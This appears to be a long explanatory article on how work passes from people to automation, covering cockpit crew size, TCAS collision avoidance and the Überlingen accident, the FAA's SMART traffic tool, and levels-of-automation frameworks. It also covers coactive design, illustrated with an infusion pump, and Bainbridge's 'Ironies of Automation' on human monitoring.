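The third cockpit seat, the flight engineer's, caused the longest dispute. Until the mid-1960s, US rules required a flight engineer on airliners heavier than 80,000 pounds. The engineers' union and the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, both wanted the seat for their own members, and in 1961 flight engineers walked out at several airlines after a ruling that favoured the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and manufacturers began to certify smaller jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. Some airlines still flew the 737 with a crew of three because their contracts with the pilots required it.

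By 1980, larger jets were coming, including the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310. Their automatic controllers would do much of the routine adjusting that an engineer did by hand. A central display would show a message when a reading went out of limits, so two pilots would rely on software to report problems that an engineer had found by scanning a wall of dials. The Air Line Pilots Association argued that new airliners needed a third crew member, and it threatened a nationwide stoppage for March 1981. President Reagan appointed a task force of three, which reported that July. It found that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. The union accepted the result, as it had agreed to do.

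The task force had records from two-pilot jets that had flown for more than a decade, which is better evidence than most such decisions get. But those jets were smaller and flew shorter routes, so comparing accident rates can't separate the effect of crew size from the effects of aircraft and route. Boeing had designed the 767 with an engineer's station available, and it now converted aircraft on the production line to the two-pilot layout.

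Airlines and manufacturers have since proposed cutting the cockpit crew from two pilots to one, at first only in cruise. One pilot would sit at the controls while the other slept, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines would need fewer pilots on long flights, which now carry three or four so that two can always be in the cockpit. Pilots' unions in Europe and the United States have campaigned against the idea.

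A 2025 study commissioned by EASA, from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded that flying with one pilot in cruise could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two in present cockpits. Its concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the grogginess of a colleague woken in an emergency, and the loss of cross-checking. The MD-80 crews relied on such cross-checks when setting their landing speeds, and current software does not replace everything the second pilot contributes to them. EASA has not ruled out revisiting the question for more advanced cockpits.

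### Collision avoidance, from alert to autopilot

At first, controllers kept aircraft apart by watching the tracks on a radar screen, judging which ones would come too close, and telling pilots to turn, climb or descend. In the 1970s the FAA added conflict alert to the computers that drove the screens. The software projects each track a minute or two ahead, much as SAGE did, and flashes a warning if two of them would come too close. It took over part of the work of noticing conflicts, but the controller still decided what to do about them.

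The next piece went to the aircraft themselves. In August 1986 an Aeroméxico airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, and 82 people died. Congress passed a law the following year that required airliners to carry an onboard system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and larger airliners in the United States had it by the end of 1993. TCAS works without any help from the ground. It sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, and their transponders, the radio units that identify them to radar, reply with their altitude. From the delay in the reply it calculates their distance, and from the change in distance their closing speed. It then estimates:

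time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners eight nautical miles apart, flying head-on at 480 knots each, will meet in 30 seconds. The collision avoidance system TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it gives a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command to climb or descend, roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange signals so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

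In the early 1990s, controllers complained that pilots were leaving their assigned altitudes without warning, often in response to alerts that looked unnecessary from the ground. Their criticism of the design was fair, because TCAS now made a decision that used to be theirs, and their screens did not show when it did so. The pilot had to tell them by radio, in the few seconds when he was busiest.

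On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 carrying two were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two positions while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and cut the main telephone lines, so when equipment in Karlsruhe warned the controllers there of the conflict, they could not reach him.

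The controller noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he did not know about either command. Both aircraft descended, and all 71 people on board died.

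Either the controller or TCAS alone would probably have separated the two aircraft. In their 2004 report, the German investigators named as immediate causes the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS advisory. They also criticised international guidance and the manuals for operators as incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction came first. The Tupolev's own manual described the controller's instructions as the primary protection and TCAS as an addition. Regulators had already had a warning in January 2001, seventeen months before the collision, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after the same conflict of instructions.

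In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for flight, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre against an advisory. Once a pilot reports one, the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions until the conflict is over. Engineers later revised the TCAS software to reverse a command more reliably when one crew was doing the opposite of the predicted manoeuvre.

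This rule made the next step easier to justify. The pilots no longer had a choice to make. They only had to move the controls promptly and by the right amount, which an autopilot can do more consistently. In 2009 regulators certified an Airbus function, first on the A380, that lets the autopilot fly the resolution advisory. The pilots watch and can disconnect it, an arrangement known as human on the loop. Over about forty years, the decision had moved from the controller to a pilot who received advice, then to a pilot who received orders, and then, on some aircraft, to the autopilot.

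The transfer is incomplete near the ground. TCAS designers suppress resolution advisories at low altitude, where a command to descend could be fatal and nearby traffic would set off constant alarms. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided close to Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's pilots had received a traffic advisory but no command to manoeuvre. A bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) includes a task force on better conflict alerts for controllers, and the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* adds sections on upgrading the onboard system, including for helicopters. Lawmakers are still trying to add software both on the ground and in the cockpit, and the two will need a rule for when they disagree, as they did in 2002.

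### SMART and the planning of traffic

The FAA's latest tool, SMART, is used much earlier. It forecasts congestion hours, days or even weeks ahead and recommends different routes and departure times. *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page FAA document, explains that the tool is needed because airlines and the agency often plan with different data on different timelines, and a conflict may not become apparent until aircraft are taxiing or already in the air.

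In June, the Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced a 12-year software contract, worth about $875 million, with Air Space Intelligence. The company had already made similar software for airline dispatchers. The new software most directly changes the work of traffic managers, who balance the number of flights against the capacity of airports and airspace. It has a less direct effect on controllers, who keep individual aircraft apart.

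SMART began limited operations around Washington's three major airports on 21 September 2026. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the agency says that staff review all recommendations and that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft.

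This keeps a human in the loop at two or three points, and the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, makes the same claim more strongly. "The machine never makes a decision," he said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. That is true in that a person accepts or rejects each proposal. But he also said that the software does the computation, and a manager cannot redo a forecast from 200 data streams to check it. Woods's worry about users who can only filter a machine's solutions applies here, as does the difficulty with Licklider's graphs.

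Officials promise that SMART will bring shorter delays, less stress for controllers and cheaper tickets. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that the FAA does not intend the tool to improve safety. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told the same reporters that SMART would be one more tool and would do little about the shortage of controllers. The agency still needs thousands more.

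Some members of Congress objected more sharply. On the day the system started, Don Beyer, a Democrat whose district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said he had learned that controllers had neither helped design it nor received training on it, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. On 9 October more than two dozen House Democrats asked the agency to pause the system. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes their claim that some front-line workers heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all.

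Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists their questions, including how the FAA measures the tool's reliability and why it chose some of the country's most congested airspace for the trial. The Democrats also feared that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That fear comes from chatbots and may be slightly misplaced, because Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive rather than generative AI. It is more likely to make a wrong forecast, which can look as convincing as a hallucination.

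On 10 November, 50 days after launch, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. Lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If it began at launch, 40 days remained when the FAA expanded the system. Officials told Davis that testing and staff training had come first, but Ryan notes that the announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing or training.

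The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. This comes to fewer than four flights a day and 30 hours saved in all. The figures don't include how many recommendations staff rejected, how many reroutings made things worse, or what traffic managers would have done without the tool. They show that the tool is being used, but they are weak evidence for a national system.

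Three days after the expansion, a communications failure led the FAA to halt departures nationwide for about four hours. Both the agency and the developer denied that SMART was responsible, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*. Later testimony in Congress supports their denials. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that officials traced the failure to a router that another contractor had installed at a site in Arkansas.

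### Advice, default, automatic action, staffing

These histories follow a rough sequence. Software first gives advice that an operator is free to ignore. Following the advice then becomes the default, so the operator needs a reason to refuse. Engineers later connect the software to the controls. Finally, employers and regulators set crew size, training and equipment on the assumption that the software will do the job.

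Each step in the transfer weakens the case for keeping a person involved in the next. Collision avoidance is the clearest example, since a rule that forbids pilots to disobey the system also removes the main reason for having them fly the manoeuvre. Cutting staff also saves money, and once the 767's displays could find faults, airlines had to justify the flight engineer's salary. Training changes after staffing does, and operators may lose the skills they used under the old arrangement.

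This sequence is common, but not every case follows it, and someone has to decide on each step. SAGE began near the automatic end, with plans for a highly automatic system in which people got the tasks that computers could not do. TCAS now acts automatically on some aircraft, but airlines still carry two pilots and the FAA still employs controllers. The radio operator's job disappeared without an advisory stage.

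Sometimes the work is only partly handed over. In the 1980s the FAA planned software whose final version would resolve conflicts between aircraft and issue the instructions itself. The modernisation programme it belonged to ran far over budget, and the agency cut it back in 1994. Controllers eventually got a related tool that predicts conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead and leaves the solution to them. The transfer stopped at advice because of cost and difficulty, not an accident. The single-pilot proposals have stalled at the staffing step because a regulator asked for proof of equal safety, which was lacking.

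The US Navy went further and decided to put physical throttles back on one type of destroyer. In August 2017 a ship of that type, the *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had been shifting control of the steering and propellers between touch-screen stations and came to believe they had lost steering. When a sailor slowed the ship, the on-screen throttles were no longer linked, so only one propeller slowed and the ship turned across the tanker's path. Investigators faulted both the design of the controls and the crew's training. The Navy announced the change in 2019, after surveying its crews.

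The Navy's return to levers is a smaller reversal than it sounds, because sailors had always decided how fast the ship should go, and electronics still carry the order from the levers to the engines. The change restored a physical representation of the order, so that everyone nearby can see whether the two propellers have the same one, and a sailor holding the levers can feel it. A paper strip works in a similar way in air traffic control, where a controller's hand on the strip shows who is dealing with an aircraft.

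Reversing a decision about staffing is harder. Ansett, an Australian airline, gave in to its unions and took its 767s with a flight engineer's station, which was possible only because Boeing still had the design and Australia still had flight engineers. Later Boeing and Airbus designs have no such station. An airline that wanted to bring back the flight engineer today would need a different cockpit and people who still know how to do the job.

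## How do designers decide what software does and what people do?

Cost, labour agreements and the available technology determined many of the transfers described so far. Since 1951, researchers have tried to give designers a more systematic method, one that starts from the work to be done and divides it between people and machines. The methods differ in what a designer must know beforehand and in how fully they specify the division.

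A hospital infusion pump is a useful device to try them on. It pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. The nurse enters the dose, the patient's weight and the strength of the solution, and the pump calculates the flow:

flow (ml per hour) = dose (micrograms per kg per minute) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (micrograms per ml)

Some infusion pumps calculate the flow rate from the patient's weight, the prescribed dose and the drug's concentration. For example, an 80-kilogram patient who needs 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, from a solution of 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, gets 15 millilitres an hour. Before these pumps, nurses did this calculation themselves and set the flow by adjusting a clamp and counting drops. Newer "smart" pumps also hold a drug library, a set of dose limits chosen by the hospital. If a dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that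 the nurse can override. If it exceeds a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse changes the entry.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 ten researchers led by the psychologist Paul Fitts planned a research programme on air traffic control for the US Air Navigation Development Board. To work out which jobs should go to people, they drew up 11 statements about what people did better than machines and what machines did better than people.

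| People | Machines of 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
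| Judgement | |

The designer sorts a list of functions into two columns, one for the machine and one for people. For the pump, this produces a sensible split. The machine calculates and meters the flow, while the nurse and doctor judge whether this patient still needs the drug.

The group had measurements to support some statements. In one flight experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft after they saw the instruments. The group admitted that other statements were little better than informed opinion. It also warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build. Machine learning has since moved pattern recognition and generalising from data at least partly into the right-hand column.

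Some of the report's better advice is outside the table. The group doubted that people could monitor complex automatic machines and suggested that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would stop a controller from breaking a basic safety rule, such as by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The pump's hard limit stops a nurse in the same way. The report also set out four possible roles for people, ranging from none to primary control with the help of better displays and computers. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex systems, credit the group with introducing levels of automation as well as the list.

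### Jordan's objection

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in such lists but objected to comparing people with machines. To compare a nurse with a pump, a designer has to describe both in the same engineering terms, such as speed, accuracy and capacity. Once someone has specified a task that exactly, an engineer can generally build a machine that does it better than a person. The comparison therefore favours the machine, and people are left with the tasks nobody has managed to specify. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, so a design should combine people's flexibility with machines' consistency to make up for what each lacks.

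*The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly complains that human engineering set out to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they were compared to. It names Fitts's remedies as training, design and automation. In 1962 Fitts called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading", and he argued that if we cannot build a machine to do what a person does, this shows only that psychologists do not yet understand how the person does it.

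Jordan's argument works well for the flow calculation, which is a formula, but less well for judgement, which the 1951 group gave to people because nobody could specify it. His alternative also gives a designer less guidance, since a designer who knows that nurse and pump are complementary still has to decide whether the pump should start by itself when a prescription arrives.

Cummings (2014) wrote in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that researchers had made little progress on how to divide work between people and software in the more than 60 years since they recognised the problem. She proposed sorting tasks by the kind of thinking they need and the uncertainty involved. Tasks that need practised skills or fixed rules are good candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable. Tasks that depend more on knowledge and on expertise in unfamiliar situations are weaker candidates.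 In this scheme, metering the drug takes skill, checking it against the library means following a rule, and choosing a dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing takes expertise. A designer who uses the scheme has to estimate how often unfamiliar situations will come up, which may be the hardest thing to know in advance.

### Ten levels of control

A list gives each function to one party. But a nurse and a pump can share a single decision in several ways, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, worked out a scale for this while reviewing the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The version most often quoted now, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, runs roughly like this:

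1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program selects this.
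10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

For each decision, designers set a rule for who proposes, who approves and who acts. Most practical arguments concern levels of automation 4 to 7. At level 4, nothing happens until a person, such as a nurse, does it herself. Level 5 is called human in the loop, and level 6 is called human on the loop.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody responds. Suppose the software proposes a change of dose just as the nurse is called to another bed. At level 5 the old dose continues, while at level 6 the new one starts. Neither default is safe in every case, because an unwanted increase in a sedative could stop a patient's breathing, and a delay in raising a drug that supports blood pressure could also be fatal. The designer has to choose a default for each drug, and the scale at least makes that choice visible.

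The scale has no level for the hard limit, which lets the pump reject what a nurse enters. Its ten levels only cover a person vetoing a computer. This omission is odd, because the SAGE consoles of the 1950s could already reject an operator's action, and Fitts's group had recommended such checks.

Other researchers drew up their own scales. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber criticised the practice of assigning each task entirely to a person or a machine. Their scale divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and includes intermediate levels of automation intended to keep the operator involved. Researchers have run many experiments on whether higher levels improve safety.

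### A level for each stage

A single level of automation poorly describes a device that does one part of a job automatically and another part hardly at all. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer sets a level for each stage, then estimates how the combination will affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The designer next considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. If the results are poor, the designer changes the levels and evaluates them again.

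For a smart pump that a nurse programs by hand, the result might be:

| Stage | Pump | Nurse | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Senses air and pressure in the line | Enters dose, weight and concentration; observes the patient | Low to moderate |
| Analysing | Calculates the flow; compares the dose with the library | Considers whether the result makes sense | High |
| Deciding | Warns at a soft limit, blocks at a hard one | Confirms the dose and starts the infusion | Low |
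| Acting | Drives the motor; stops if it detects air or a blockage | Connects the line, clears faults, restarts | High |

This profile separates two improvements that a vendor might describe in the same words. Connecting the pump to the hospital's electronic records, so that nobody has to type in the prescription, raises the level of automation in the first stage. Letting software adjust the dose based on the patient's measurements raises it in the third. Automated insulin systems already do this for people with diabetes, using a glucose sensor to adjust delivery every few minutes.

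Wickens had also led a US National Research Council panel on air traffic control, which in 1998 recommended high automation for gathering and analysing information. For decisions with a lot of uncertainty and risk, the panel said software should only suggest an action. TCAS does much more, since it commands pilots to climb or descend, and on some aircraft the autopilot carries out the command. The short time available is a good reason for this exception, because pilots about 30 seconds from a collision can't usefully discuss a suggestion. The system also has only a few possible commands to choose from.

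The four stages do not cover errors that pass from one to the next. If the nurse types the patient's weight in pounds, 176, into the field for kilograms, the pump calculates a flow of 33 millilitres an hour instead of 15, and the patient gets more than twice the intended amount of the drug. The screen still shows a dose of 5, well within the library's limits, because the calculation is correct for a patient who weighs 176 kilograms. Some libraries also limit weight, but some patients do weigh 176 kilograms, and a limit low enough to catch this mistake would obstruct their treatment.

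### Scales for cars and aircraft

The best-known scale outside research is J3016, which the engineering body SAE International first published for cars in 2014. The US road safety regulator adopted it in 2016.

| Level | The system | The driver, while it is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
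| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in when needed |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road, in stated conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does the same, and reaches a safe state without help if something fails | Need not respond |
| 5 | Does this wherever a person could drive | Need not respond |

The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the system. The level indicates what the manufacturer designed the system to be responsible for and little about how well it drives, so two cars could behave identically on the same motorway and still be on opposite sides of that boundary. A higher level also doesn't mean a more versatile car, since a level 4 shuttle may be confined to one campus while a level 2 car can help its driver across a continent.

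Level numbers on one scale do not match those on another. Automatic emergency braking is level 0 in J3016 because it intervenes only for a moment. On the ten-level scale, a system that brakes without asking and then tells the driver would be level 7.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has written a scale specifically for AI. Guidance it published in 2024 has three levels, each with two classes:

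- 1A: the AI helps a person acquire or analyse information.
- 1B: it helps the person choose a decision or action.
- 2A, "cooperation": it carries out tasks allocated in advance, to help the person reach his or her own goal.
- 2B, "collaboration": it works with the person towards a shared goal, and the two can change who does what as they go.
- 3A: it decides and acts, and a person can override it.
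- 3B: it decides and acts, and nobody can override it.

Level 1 follows the stages of the 2000 model. SMART, the American traffic-planning tool, would fall into class 1B, because managers accept or reject what it recommends. The 2024 guidance covered only levels 1 and 2. The class affects how much a developer must demonstrate before EASA will approve a system, so a company has an interest in describing its software as advice even if the people using it have no time to question its recommendations.

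### The substitution myth

Both lists and levels encourage designers to assume that a machine can take over one task without changing the others. David Woods and his colleagues call this assumption the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that no refinement of the methods for dividing tasks between them will help people and automation coordinate, because automation changes the work itself and people adapt their skills and routines to it.

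For example, connecting the infusion pump to electronic records moves the task of typing in the prescription from the nurse to software, but it also creates new work. Someone has to link each pump to the right patient, usually by scanning barcodes. If a doctor changes the prescription, the nurse has to notice whether the change has reached the pump. In an emergency, she may need to start a drug before anyone has entered an order, and reconcile the record later. Typing also gave her a moment to think about the number, much as placing a paper strip on the board made Mackay's controllers register a new flight. None of this work was on the designer's original list of functions, so no method of dividing up that list could have allocated it.

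Fitts's group had seen an example of this in most of the control centres it studied. New boards for flight strips hid the controller's work from his assistant, so the assistant could no longer help with much of it and received little training on the job. The group warned that the US aviation authority might soon have to set up special schools for controllers.

Dekker and Woods want designers to ask a different question about people and automation: "How do we make them get along together?" This is good advice, but somebody still has to allocate tasks, for example by deciding whether the pump may start without a nurse's approval. Their argument is strongest against designers who make that decision once, on paper, and never check how it affected the ward.

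A related criticism is that levels describe the machine but not how it and people work together. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) instead centre design on interdependence, the ways in which each party's work relies on the other's. For example, two pumps at level 5 could show a nurse different information. One might show a proposed dose and an "approve" button, while the other also shows the current dose, the patient's blood pressure over the past hour and the reason for the change. Only the second gives the nurse much chance of spotting a bad proposal.

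More capable AI makes approval harder still. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* reports that Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake. A person who can't tell can't properly approve or veto the move, which makes the middle levels of the ten-level scale less reliable. Moving to the top of the scale and letting the software act alone doesn't solve this, because the software can also fail. The problem is less serious for the pump as long as its software proposes doses that a nurse can compare with ordinary practice, but it would become more serious if the software found unusual combinations of drugs that worked for reasons nobody on the ward could check.

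### What the defenders of levels concede

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a paper by Kaber on the assumptions behind such scales, along with replies from other researchers. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber, who had helped create the 1999 scale, conceded that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning "heartily agree" with him that the models should also include teamwork and trust.

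They also discuss the human performance data needed to make predictions from levels. Fitts's group had called for a research programme to collect such data, and specialists were still raising the problem nearly 35 years later. Without the data, a designer who has placed a pump at level 5 can't predict how often nurses will approve a wrong dose.

Levels still have a more modest use as a design aid. A design team that uses them has to state who approves an action and what happens if nobody answers. Regulators and manufacturers can describe this in the same terms, and experimenters can compare two designs that differ by one step. Endsley, in the same exchange, argued that the level of automation remains a key part of designing autonomous systems. This seems right, since a pump either waits for the nurse or acts without waiting, whether or not its designer uses a scale. But knowing the level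 is only a start, and most of the design still has to be decided.

### Designing for joint work

The most developed alternative comes from robotics. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets three requirements for people and machines that depend on each other. Each party should be observable, so that the other can see its relevant state and what it knows about the task. Each should be predictable enough for the other to plan around. Each should also be directable, so that the other can influence what it does through a command, suggestion or warning.

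The designer begins with a table of the tasks and the abilities each one needs. For every ability, the table records whether a person or the software could do the work, how reliably, and whether the other could help. Where one could do the work alone but not reliably, help from the other would be worth having. The designer then uses the table to list the information and controls that the person and the software need from each other. The designer can later choose a fixed division of tasks, or several divisions that people switch between as conditions change.

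For the infusion pump, the requirements might lead to a design like this:

| | What the pump provides | What the nurse provides |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Dose, flow, and the weight used, with its source and date | A signal that she is changing the bag, so the pump does not treat the pause as a fault |
| Predictable | Time until the bag is empty; the same response to a blockage on every pump in the ward | A planned time for the next change of dose |
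| Directable | Controls to pause, adjust or return to the previous dose | A response when the pump requests a check of an entry |

The pounds-and-kilograms error shows how joint design differs from allocation. Fitts's list assigns arithmetic to the pump, which did it correctly. In the joint design, the screen shows the 176 kilograms beside the 80 in the patient's record and prompts the nurse to check. The pump can detect the mismatch, which the nurse might have missed on her own, but it cannot determine which figure is right. That judgment is left to the nurse, who can see the patient.

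The requirements can conflict with each other and with safety rules. A fully directable pump would let the nurse override the hard limit that is meant to stop her. A fully observable one might fill its screen with figures that nobody reads, and every request for a check interrupts someone. The three requirements also don't determine who should make the final decision, so a designer still needs something like a level of automation for that. They don't show that the finished pump will prevent harm either. Showing that requires trials on a ward, with several pumps per patient and more than one patient per nurse.

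A recent method applies similar ideas to AI for electricity networks, railways and air traffic. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* observes that better AI makes its own failures harder to recognise, and argues against designs that use people as a "firewall" for its deficiencies. Designers using the method analyse how skilled workers think, then describe the roles of the person and the AI in particular scenarios. Finally, they list the knowledge each human role requires, including knowledge that workers can't easily put into words, and how workers will acquire it. On the hospital ward, designers would have to plan how a new nurse who has never had to work out a flow rate learns to recognise an abnormal one.

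## Can people monitor a system that rarely fails?

Nearly every design described so far leaves a person to monitor the system. A nurse watches the infusion pump, two pilots watch the autopilot fly an avoidance manoeuvre, and FAA specialists read SMART's recommendations before passing them on. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who leave people to monitor automation are often giving them an impossible task.

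Bainbridge was writing a few years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for systems without operators. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) counts about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016. Many of them test its premises, which she had only a few experiments to support.

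### Bainbridge's premises

Her argument begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate whatever they can. The designers' own mistakes may then become a major source of trouble, and the operator is left with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks weren't chosen to suit a person or to fit together, and the designers may have given little thought to what an operator needs to do them. The tasks are usually to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

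Bainbridge cited wartime research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An audible alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers often make operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

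Even an operator who never tired would struggle to check the computer's decisions. The computer works faster, considers more variables and applies more exact criteria than a person can, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis the operator could reject a decision if the plant had installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

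This premise is too strong, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A nurse doesn't need to redo the pump's arithmetic to see that her patient doesn't weigh 176 kilograms. The premise holds best when the operator has no separate evidence to compare with the computer's answer, as with a traffic forecast built from 200 streams of data.

Taking over is also hard because the operator may not know what the process is doing. Operators who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, made up more of predictions and decisions they have already made than of raw readings. An operator running the tank by hand might know that a delivery is due at eleven and that the valve has been slow to respond since breakfast. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their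 shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act within a minute of an alarm doesn't have that time, and their skills may be rusty as well.

Her last premise concerns morale. At one automated plant she knew of, when no managers were there, the night crew would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, though it is a single anecdote and the crew may just have been trying to stay awake. She thought one of the worst kinds of job was one that is boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the skills it requires.

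Together, the premises imply that automation paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. Strauch mentions a supporting early experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people noticed failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one. Bainbridge, however, also reported Ephrath and Young's finding that people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Controlling a process keeps people informed about it, but it also uses attention they may need elsewhere.

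### What she recommended

Several of Bainbridge's remedies reduce reliance on the operator's attention. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. Where a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When a failure develops more slowly, an operator can gain time with responses practised so often that they need little thought.

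Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. When a controller compensates well for a fault, the operator may not notice it. Suppose a leaking pipe slowly adds to the flow into a tank. The controller opens the outlet valve a little further each hour, and the level stays on target until the valve is fully open. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until then. Bainbridge proposed that the automation also monitor for unusual movements, which here would mean an alarm on the valve position.

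In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested keeping operators able to step in by giving them a short period of manual control in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, practice on a simulator. No simulator can present a fault nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general strategies. She pointed out that the most successful automation may require the largest investment in training because operators almost never have to step in.

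Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a speed, that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Few software buyers would accept that loss of efficiency today. Bainbridge also doubted that easier displays were always better, since people remember information better when they have had to think about it.

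### What happens to attention on a long watch

The Royal Air Force had turned to Mackworth because radar observers on submarine patrols over the Bay of Biscay were missing more and more signals as their watches went on. He built the Clock Test, in which a pointer moves round a dial in regular steps and occasionally makes a double step, which the observer has to report. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that correct detections fell by an average of about 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, most of the loss came early, and at least half of it within 15 minutes.

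Observers get worse within half an hour, but they still detect signals, and the decline is smaller than Bainbridge's sentence suggests. It also varies with the task. In several experiments where people watched between 6 and 36 sources, performance barely fell over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. Mackworth found that shorter spells of watching, breaks and feedback all helped, and that amphetamines helped for a while.

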